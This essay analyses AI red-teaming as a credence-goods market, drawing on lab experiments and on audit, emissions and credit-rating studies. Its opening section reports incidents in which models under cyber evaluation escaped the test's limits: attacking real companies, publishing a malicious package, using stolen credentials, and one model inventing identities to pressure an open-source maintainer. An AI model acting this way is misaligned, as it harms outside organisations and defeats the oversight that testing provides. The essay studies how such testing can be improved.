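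OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, and by the second it had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access. It did have access, and it broke into real organisations' systems:

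- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.
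- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from the same test environment. The Record reported in early August that Meta had confirmed Irregular was involved in Meta's own incident, and Google's case became public in September.

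Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by Irregular's other customers to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name isn't in use, but this time it overlooked a little-known real domain. In a handful of runs, models attacked that domain instead of the simulated company. This explains the Opus 4.7 incident but not the malicious package or the 9,000 scanned targets, which Anthropic says came from different scenarios.

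Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while gathering material for METR to examine. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, in a test built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

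UK AISI failed in a different way. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but did not tell them what else they could use it for. According to UK AISI's own report, models took 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Three days after the runs began on 25 July, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

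The institute later reported another mistake that seems to have harmed nobody. In December it announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) includes, among the institute's published caveats, that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. The institute volunteered an error that weakened its own headline result, which is some evidence that professional pride works, at least at a public body with no client to lose.

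### How the errors surfaced

These cases show that people can discover a tester's error and trace it to a named firm. Discovery took a long time, though, when nobody was watching the network. UK AISI noticed its problem in three days, but Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the next earliest, from April, for about three months. In that time, a laboratory that orders a test every few months could have hired the same tester again.

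The discovery also depended partly on luck, since Anthropic looked because a competitor had disclosed an unrelated breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The public registry's automatic security removed the malicious package after about an hour online, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the episode until the July review. Tracing the package to a test still required a buyer with complete transcripts.

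Irregular gives some reasons for the delay. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of behaviour that looks like an attack, because the model is supposed to attack something. And the laboratories typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. These reasons are fair, and they apply to any buyer who hopes to judge a tester from its logs.

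Even after the facts were known, the two companies shared the blame. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and said that both companies could have checked internet access beforehand and read the logs more carefully. It decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible for an investigation, but a court deciding who should pay would need a more precise division of responsibility. Neither company's account mentions compensation between them.

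Journalists and clients could also have blamed the wrong firm. ComplexDiscovery says Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach or in another incident involving a model called Kimi, and warns against treating the failures as one. A tester's reputation can suffer for a competitor's error if buyers remember only that "an AI test went wrong".

### Why a shallow search leaves less evidence

Unintended internet access leaves a recognisable trace, such as a public web address in a log, so Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for it. A tester's shallow search for flaws leaves no comparable trace. To detect it, a reviewer must think of the attacks that the tester never tried. An escaped model also harms people outside the test, while a missed flaw harms nobody until an attacker exploits it.

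Testing before release missed a weakness in Mythos 5. Selected organisations were already using the model by July, when UK AISI tested it. A joint review by UK AISI and Anthropic, published on 23 October, found that during that test the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

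Anthropic had acknowledged in September, after analysing the earlier incidents, that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In this case the missed flaw came to light within months, the developer learned of it, and it was in the version that had been tested. But it's hard to say that a careful tester would have thought of that exercise, and Anthropic blamed a gap in its own test suite. The discovery therefore didn't show which outside testers had been diligent.

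### Which engagements reveal their quality

Some red teaming is close to an experience good, because ordinary use soon exposes flaws the tester missed. The table gives a judgement for several kinds of engagement, based on who would notice a missed flaw.

| Question the tester had to answer | Who would notice a missed flaw | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Does a public chatbot give offensive answers? | Users, often within days | Experience good |
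| Can shoppers trick an agent into paying refunds? | The retailer, if it checks its accounts | Experience good, after a delay |
| Can outsiders extract customers' addresses? | Perhaps only the thief | Credence good |
| Will a model help someone make a biological weapon? | A few specialists, who may report it privately | Credence good |
| Does an unreleased model misbehave in rare situations? | Only people with access to it | Credence good |

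Reputation is most likely to work for the public chatbot, because thousands of people repeat part of the tester's work for free. Even there, the buyer learns that the chatbot fails before it learns whether the tester's search was shallow. The retailer can track refunds closely to find a missed flaw sooner and limit the loss. With biological weapons and unreleased models, where a missed flaw could do the most damage, waiting for failures is dangerous and the buyer would learn little from it. A buyer of those tests needs to examine the work directly, through logs or a second search.

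### A register that links tests to incidents

Nobody seems to have measured how often missed flaws come to light. Public incident databases supply part of the data a researcher would need. For example, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, names Irregular alongside the laboratories whose models it was testing. But these databases don't show how many engagements went well, and they omit any search for flaws that nobody has reported.

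A more useful register would connect each incident to earlier tests of the system. When they finished a job, testers would enter the system's version, the scope, the dates and the hours worked. After an incident, an independent reviewer would record whether the flaw was in scope, whether it existed in the tested version, and how long an expert needed to reproduce it. Entries would have to be compulsory, or at least a condition of insurance. As The Record noted, Irregular's own account of its investigation did not give the total number of incidents, and a tester with something worse to hide would leave out more.

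The register would not include flaws that stay hidden, so researchers would also have to re-test a random sample of old engagements. Suppose they thoroughly re-test 200 systems that shallow testers examined a year earlier, using the original versions and scopes, and find serious missed flaws in 80. If the register already links 16 of those flaws to incidents, about 20% of missed flaws come to light within a year. Only 40% of the shallow tests missed a serious flaw, so the detection probability would be at most 8%, which is too low for reputation to protect the yearly buyer. It would reach the necessary 14% if about 35% of missed flaws came to light and the buyer could trace all of them to the tester.

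## Which remedies work in credence-goods experiments?

No experiment seems to have given red-team testers different contracts and counted the flaws they missed. Economists have run similar experiments in which students use laboratory computers to buy and sell an imaginary repair. The experimenters know what each buyer needed and what each seller did, so they can count cheating that a real buyer would never notice.

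Much of this work starts from a model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer published in 2006. They concluded that, under certain conditions, either liability or verifiability is enough to eliminate cheating in a market.

### Why one safeguard should be enough

In the model, a customer has a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The seller posts a price for each treatment, finds out what the customer needs, and then chooses what to provide and what to charge for. The customer discovers a mistake only if he had the major problem and got the cheap treatment. The model also assumes that customers are alike and stay with the seller who examined them.

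In a later experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, the buyer's problem is major half the time. The two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and a working repair is worth 10 to the buyer. If they don't trade, each gets 1.6.

With no safeguard, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The repair then works half the time and is worth 5 on average, so a buyer who can get 1.6 by staying out will pay at most 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so the seller can charge no more than 3. Her profit is 1, which is less than she gets by not trading, so the market collapses.

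Liability forces the seller to fix the problem, and the cheapest way to do so is to provide the right treatment, at an average cost of 4. She will still charge the higher price every time, but buyers expect this and treat the higher price as the only price. At a price of 8, the buyer keeps 2 and the seller earns 4 on average.

Under verifiability, the seller must charge for the treatment she provided, but she can still choose the wrong one. A selfish seller provides whichever treatment has the larger markup over its cost. At prices of 6 and 10 both markups are 4, so she has no reason to choose the wrong one. When markups differ, buyers can tell from the prices which treatment she will provide and allow for that, so in theory sellers do best to set equal markups.

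In the invented example, a thorough red-team engagement costs the tester $120,000 and a shallow one $20,000. A liable tester would quote one price and search as deeply as the system required. A tester whose work the buyer can verify would add the same profit to both jobs, say $30,000, and charge $150,000 or $50,000. If it instead added a profit to every hour, a tester with idle staff would earn more by recommending the longer job.

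Equal markups only make the seller indifferent between the two treatments. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller provides the treatment the buyer needs, and an experiment can test this assumption.

### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck and colleagues created 16 versions of the market by including or leaving out liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. They recruited 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In versions with reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before and look up their own past trades with them, but not how those sellers had treated others. In versions with competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them. In the other versions, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random. In every version, buyers saw their payoff after each round and could tell from it whether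 the repair had worked.

The table gives each market's efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together achieved. A market where nobody traded would score zero.

| Safeguard | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
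| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability alone brought no measurable improvement. Without reputation or competition, sellers undertreated 53% of buyers with major problems with no safeguard in place and 60% with verifiability alone. Buyers in those two markets earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out.

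Competition cut prices by about two units but did not improve efficiency when there was no safeguard. None of the differences in the table's top row is statistically significant. Buyers mostly chose the seller who charged the least for the expensive treatment, which gave sellers little reason to provide that treatment.

When liability was the only safeguard, the average price paid for repairs rose from 7.08 to 7.77. Competition lowered it to 5.42, but sellers then earned only 1.23 per round, less than if they had not traded. Real testers in that position would eventually have to raise their prices or leave the market.

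Contrary to the prediction, the market without safeguards did not collapse, partly because some sellers were honest. In the version without reputation or competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although the rules did not reward them for it.

### Why verifying the service did so little

The theory relies on equal markups, but sellers in the basic verifiability market posted them only about 4% of the time. Their most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices split the gains evenly when the seller is honest, with buyer and seller each earning 4 on a minor problem and 2 on a major one. But because the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, she doubles her profit by undertreating a buyer with a major problem.

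Equal markups did not reliably produce honesty either. When sellers posted them, they gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap one. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 if the seller is honest and 2 if she overtreats him. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers overtreated because they disliked earning less than the buyer and could avoid it without reducing their own earnings.

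Verifiability worked better when combined with reputation and competition. Efficiency reached 46%, and undertreatment fell from 60% to 36%. Reputation seems to account for most of that fall, since undertreatment was already down to 38% when the experimenters added only reputation, although that drop was not statistically significant. Adding competition then raised the share of buyers who traded from 60% to 93%.

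Adding reputation and competition to verifiability also brought prices closer to equal markups. The costs of the two treatments differed by 4, while their prices differed by an average of 1.9 in the basic verifiability market and 3.0 with reputation and competition. A seller's gain from undertreating therefore fell from about 2 to about 1. This is the experiment's best evidence for disclosure as a remedy, but the resulting 46% efficiency is still well below the 71% in the least efficient market with liability.

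### Price competition and public records

Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only their own history with each seller, and reputation might have worked better if they had also seen other buyers' histories. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) tested this with 320 participants and the same costs and values. Some buyers saw only their own past trades, while others saw every buyer's. Sellers set their own prices in some markets. In the others, the experimenters fixed prices at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds and much lower afterwards.

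Undertreatment and overcharging were both significantly more common when sellers competed on price. Buyers were less likely to return to a seller who had undertreated them when prices were fixed, but under competition such sellers lowered their prices in later rounds. That pushed prices down for honest sellers too and left them with less profit to protect, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a reputation is worth keeping only if good work earns a premium.

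With public records, undertreatment was lower when prices were fixed and higher when sellers competed, but neither difference was statistically significant. When sellers competed, overcharging was significantly higher with public records. A public register of missed flaws could have a similar effect in red teaming if testers with poor records cut their prices and buyers accepted the lower prices.

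The results do not show that fixed prices are always better. In an earlier experiment that Mimra and colleagues cite, buyers could not recognise sellers, and the market was more efficient when sellers set their own prices. A price floor gives sellers a profit to lose, but they can lose it only if buyers know which sellers to avoid.

### When finding the problem takes work

In all these repair experiments, sellers can learn for free what the buyer needs. A red-team tester has to search for that information, and the search is most of the job. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat hidden diagnostic effort as a separate moral hazard problem in their 2020 review.

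We can use the numbers from the 2011 experiment to see how costly diagnosis changes the theory. Suppose diagnosing each buyer costs the seller d and nobody else can see whether she did it. Under liability, she can skip diagnosis only by giving every buyer the expensive treatment, which costs 6. If she diagnoses, her average cost is 4 + d, so she will diagnose if d is below 2.

Under verifiability, a selfish seller still has no incentive to do a diagnosis that the buyer can't see. With prices of 6 and 10, she earns 4 whichever treatment she provides, but only 4 − d if she pays d to diagnose first, so she will skip the diagnosis even if it is very cheap. Other prices don't help, because if one treatment has a larger markup, she will provide that one to everybody.

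Dulleck and colleagues note that liability gives sellers an incentive to overtreat when their diagnosis is imperfect. A red-team tester offering a warranty could tell every retailer to switch off its refund tool, then refuse to pay out under the warranty if the retailer kept it on. Giving that advice takes almost no work, so liability could lead testers to make cautious recommendations instead of searching carefully for flaws.

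Second opinions can reveal that a seller skipped the diagnosis, though they had mixed results in experiments. They can also discourage sellers from diagnosing if the buyer takes one seller's advice to a cheaper seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention another paper of theirs, on competition between experts and discounters whose customers use the experts' advice for free, in a footnote to their 2006 article. A tester that writes a detailed attack plan to win a job faces the same risk, because the buyer can give the plan to a firm that spent nothing on it.

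### Disclosure in a market of opaque AI systems

More recently, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether buyers can use incomplete information about quality. Online, 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time.

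Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. In a pool of seven good systems and three lemons, eight systems therefore had high labels, including one lemon.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Share of high-label systems that were good | Coins gained from labels per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
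| 3 | 88% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so the labels were worth about one extra correct answer in ten when lemons were rare. With labels, people chose better systems but did not delegate more often. When there were nine lemons, the label gave little protection because a system with a high label was still probably bad.

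Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw a second measure, of data quality, that identified the good system with certainty. They earned 91.4 coins more per ten decisions than people with no information. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, and over the experiment they earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have by always delegating.

If red-team buyers respond the same way, requiring testers to disclose their hours and access would help most in a market where most testers are already good. If many firms that looked diligent searched badly, a satisfactory disclosure would be weak evidence of thorough testing. Erlei and colleagues tested only how buyers behave. Their simulated sellers could not change their quality, raise their prices or manipulate the labels, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure makes sellers work harder.

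### How far the results apply to red teaming

The students saw their payoffs after every round, so when a seller always provided the cheap treatment, half her buyers could see that it had failed. Red-team buyers may detect far fewer shallow searches, in which case reputation would help them even less than it helped buyers in the experiment, where its effect was already weak. Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with similar games about experience goods, in which buyers always detected cheating and reputation had a much larger effect.

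Feedback also made the student buyers cautious. In the markets without liability, 57% traded again in the round after a satisfactory repair, but only 32% did so after being undertreated. Red-team buyers that never learn of missed flaws would not develop this caution.

The liability result is too optimistic for a different reason. The software removed undertreatment from the seller's options, so no buyer had to prove a claim and no seller went bankrupt. The market reached 84% efficiency when shallow work was impossible, a condition no warranty can guarantee.

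Verifiability could work either worse or better in red teaming than it did for the students. It could work worse because diagnosis was free in the experiments, whereas red teamers have to search for problems, and checking the treatment doesn't show whether the seller searched. But it could work better because the logs of a red-team engagement record much of the search, which the students could not observe. A retailer that orders 300 hours of attacks on its refund tool can check the logs to see whether it got them, whereas the students could not order a particular treatment because they relied on the seller to know which one they needed.

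Logs should therefore help most when the buyer already knows how deep a search it wants, and least when it relies on the tester to recommend the depth. They could still prevent overcharging for working time, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report was the main kind of fraud found in undercover visits to Austrian computer repair shops.

Students may also behave differently from professionals. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which car mechanics were significantly more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary repairs, possibly out of habits from their training. Red teamers might have better habits, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment with them. Every buyer in these experiments also wanted the repair to work, so the results don't show which remedies work when the buyer prefers a lenient tester.

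The findings about reputation and price competition probably apply best to red teaming, because its buyers get less feedback than the students did. Liability had a much larger effect than verifiability in the experiments, but that difference is less certain to carry over. Real liability is weaker than the laboratory version, and detailed logs could let buyers check more than the students could.

### An experiment on paid testers

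Economists have tested sellers in real markets by planting problems. Mimra and colleagues describe a study by Henry Schneider, who took a car with known defects to garages. He told some that he lived nearby and wanted a lasting relationship, and others that he was about to move away. He found widespread overtreatment and undertreatment, but no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced either.

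A similar study could hire commercial red teams to test copies of a shopping agent with planted flaws, some easy and some hard to find. The researchers would randomly assign four contracts: a fixed fee alone, the fee plus full logs for an independent reviewer, the fee plus a penalty the team pays for each serious flaw it misses, and the fee plus both. Testers would know that someone might search the system again later, but not which jobs belonged to the study. They could agree in advance that some of their clients that year would be researchers.

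The researchers would know every planted flaw, so they could also vary how often the buyer learned of a miss and how often a valid claim succeeded. That would show how quickly reputation and liability weaken as detection gets worse. The buyer should specify the hours in half the jobs and ask the tester to recommend them in the other half, to test whether logs help only buyers who know what they need. Some systems should have no planted flaws, to show whether testers with a warranty recommend needless restrictions.

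The study would be expensive but feasible. Suppose each system has one planted flaw, which testers find 40% of the time under the plain contract and 60% under a better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 95 engagements per contract, or 380 in total. At $25,000 each, the price Forrester gives for basic automated testing, these would cost $9.5 million. Planting ten flaws in each system could reduce this to roughly 140 engagements and $3.5 million, if a tester's success on one flaw were only moderately correlated with its success on the others.

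The experiment should mainly measure the share of planted flaws that testers find, with hours worked as a secondary measure. If reviewing logs increased the hours worked but not the share of flaws found, it would reduce overbilling without improving the search. If it improved the search as much as making testers pay for missed flaws did, the 2011 result on verifiability would not apply to red teaming. Buyers could then rely on logs without having to prove who was to blame for a breach.

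## What happens in other markets where the inspected party pays?

Every buyer in the credence-goods experiments wanted the repair to work. But a factory owner who needs a pollution report, or a driver who needs an emissions certificate, may prefer an inspector who finds nothing. Like red-team buyers, they usually choose and pay the inspector themselves, and economists have measured how this affects inspection results.

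### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory hires the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water. Under the rules, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

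The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest type in their study, cost roughly 40,000. With the regulator, they ran a two-year trial on all 473 eligible plants around two large cities. About half the plants went on choosing their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

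- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

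The engineers also took readings at some plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as narrowly within it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and 19% narrowly within it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The four changes together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The reform therefore changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting honest ones. If red-team testers behave similarly, a buyer should care at least as much about the contract's terms as about the tester's honesty.

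Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely, made nearly all the reductions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also made the estimated fall larger. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

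The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid only 24,000 rupees could not afford to take the samples. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. And if factories chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win work, even with some re-checks.

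The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too.

The bonus alone probably wasn't enough to make auditors take real readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. Auditors presumably also feared losing future work or their certification, so the re-checks may have influenced them more than the payments attached to those checks.

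### Drivers who choose their inspector

California requires most drivers to have their car's emissions tested every two years, and private garages do the testing. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reports that, for the same type of car, garages cut the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%. An inspector could help a car pass by, for instance, warming up the engine first or being less strict about the equipment under the bonnet.

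Garages also sell the repairs that a failed car needs, so they had a reason to fail too many cars. A red-team tester that sells AI defences has the same conflict. But in California, garages' wish to please customers evidently mattered more. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) concluded that drivers can generally give inspectors an incentive to help them pass. Hubbard's later paper examined how, and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. He estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits.

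Drivers couldn't look up a garage's failure rate, partly because regulators had blocked publication of the figures. This matters for the design of a public register of red-team engagements, because if the register showed how often each tester finds serious flaws, a buyer who wanted a clean report could choose a tester who rarely finds them.

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that roughly one in 100 cars that should have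 failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

New stations, which had no regular customers yet, responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established stations did. A new red-teaming firm could be tempted to win its first clients the same way.

Fixed prices improved sellers' behaviour in one of the laboratory experiments. New York's stations also had fixed prices, but their customers wanted a pass. A minimum price for red teaming might therefore help buyers who want a thorough search, while testers would still compete for other buyers by being lenient. Bennett and colleagues did not compare fixed prices with free ones, so their study can't show that fixing prices made leniency worse.

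### What a third rating agency did to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. The two older agencies' ratings went up, matched market interest rates less closely and became worse at predicting default. The poorer predictions matter most because higher ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer.

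Fitch may not have caused the decline. It could have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for differences between industries.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* examines structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) at a time when the established agencies had very poor reputations. It finds that new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, and offers suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained business. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained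 market share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, a complex kind of structured debt. As Duflo and colleagues summarise it, the internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the skill to produce better ratings. A red-team buyer or an insurer could ask whether the tester has staff who never deal with the client and who review the findings before the report goes out.

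If the more worrying of these results also holds for red teaming, attracting more testers could lower prices and shorten waiting times without making any tester stricter.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Websites could pay TRUSTe, a certification company, for a seal saying that they met its privacy standards. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked how SiteAdvisor, a website safety service, had rated more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor considered 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so the seal on its own was a reason to trust a site less. The difference remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

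Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that certifiers did little checking and so attracted the sites that most needed to look honest. A well-known shop may not bother with a seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which looks for unsafe sites and may not measure the same thing as a privacy standard. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first.

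Both sides' numbers could be right. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy and those sites are 2.5 times as likely as the others to apply for a seal. They then make up about 6% of applicants, and the certifier has to reject 60% of them just to make its certified sites as trustworthy as the average site. A certifier that rejects 12% of all applicants could easily do that, but only if its rejections include enough of the untrustworthy ones.

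The same calculation applies to a voluntary red-team report. In the earlier invented example, half of all systems had a serious flaw. If companies with flawed systems are 2.5 times as likely to commission a report to show customers, a clean report from a thorough tester lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 33%, while one from a shallow tester raises it to 67%.

The companies that order red teaming could equally be the more careful ones, and then even a shallow test would be a better sign about the product. Nobody seems to have compared AI products with and without such reports or certificates. A researcher could do this cheaply by running the same public set of attacks on both groups, much as Edelman used SiteAdvisor's ratings.

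### Inspectors who stayed strict

Some inspectors in these markets resisted the pressure, even though the inspected party chose or employed them. The clearest case is in Hubbard's California data, where dealers failed nearly new cars about as often as state officials did. The manufacturer's warranty covered emissions repairs on these cars, so a failure cost the driver little and the dealer lost little goodwill by reporting it.

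Chain stores such as Sears also failed more cars than independent garages did, and so did businesses with many inspectors. Hubbard's explanation is that an inspector in a large business gains little personally when a satisfied driver comes back. A large red-teaming firm could likewise be stricter if the people who write the report don't depend on winning that client's next contract. If their bonuses do depend on it, the firm's size offers less protection against a lenient report.

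In New York, 442 inspection stations served only the fleets of their own organisations, such as police departments and electricity companies. These stations were not more lenient when there were more stations nearby. With no competitor nearby, they passed about four percentage points fewer vehicles than public stations did, after controls for mileage and model. Fleet vehicles may get heavier use, but these results don't suggest that inspectors who work for the vehicle's owner are always more lenient. The owner has to keep the vehicle running and gains no customer by passing it.

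Among the public stations, competition had less effect when the test was harder to manipulate. A mechanic could hide a fault by clearing the car's diagnostic computer, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000, but only one on later cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

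Good clients may also seek out another inspector to set themselves apart. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied S&P's entry into the market for rating insurers, where A.M. Best was already established. Within each of A.M. Best's rating categories, the better insurers chose to buy a second rating from S&P. That makes sense if they expected S&P to distinguish them from weaker companies with the same grade. An AI company with a very secure product could hire a demanding tester for the same reason, provided its customers know which testers are demanding.

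### Which AI engagements are similar?

The four markets differ in ways that affect how much they can teach a red-team buyer.

| Market | Who mainly suffers from a missed problem | What the inspector judges | A second inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | People living nearby | Amount of each pollutant, against a legal limit | Fairly cheap, within days |
| Car emissions | Everyone who breathes the air | Pass or fail, mostly by machine | Very cheap |
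| Credit ratings | Investors | Chance of default, which takes years to check | Expensive for complex debt |
| Website seals | Visitors to the site | Compliance with the certifier's rules | Cheap if another service already rates sites |

In all four markets, most of the harm falls on someone other than the client, so the client has little reason to want a strict inspector. That isn't true of the retailer's private test of its refund tool, so the experiments on sellers who cheat their customers are a better guide to it. A retailer that needs a clean report on whether its agent leaks shoppers' addresses is more like the driver of an old car, because a leak would mostly harm the shoppers.

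A cheap second inspection can help whoever orders it. Gujarat's regulator could use one to check the auditor, while a New York driver whose car had failed could use one to find a more lenient station. An insurer that wants to learn from a second red-team test should therefore commission it or insist on seeing every report.

Engagements that run a fixed set of attacks most closely resemble emissions tests and pollution audits. Suppose a tester reports that 2% of 1,000 standard prompts got through, and an independent re-check of the same version finds 5%. If the true rate were the same both times, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 re-checks, so the insurer could reasonably question the tester. Re-checks like Gujarat's should work well for such tests, and they would be fairly cheap because software can send the prompts.

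An open-ended search is much harder to check this way, because even a thorough tester misses some flaws. With the invented figures used earlier, a reviewer would have to thoroughly re-test about 20 of one tester's clean reports to have an 80% chance of identifying a shallow tester and less than a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a thorough one. Few testers complete that many comparable jobs in a year, so reviewers would also have to read the logs.

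Testing an unreleased model for biological dangers is most like rating complex debt. Outsiders would bear most of the harm from a mistake, the judgement is difficult, and a second opinion requires scarce specialists and the AI lab's permission. The main difference is again that the lab can fix what the tester finds.

A common fund that chooses and pays the assessors for AI red teaming would reproduce two of Gujarat's four changes, independent assignment and pooled payment, but not the re-checks or the pay for accuracy. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore not a good forecast of what such a fund would achieve.

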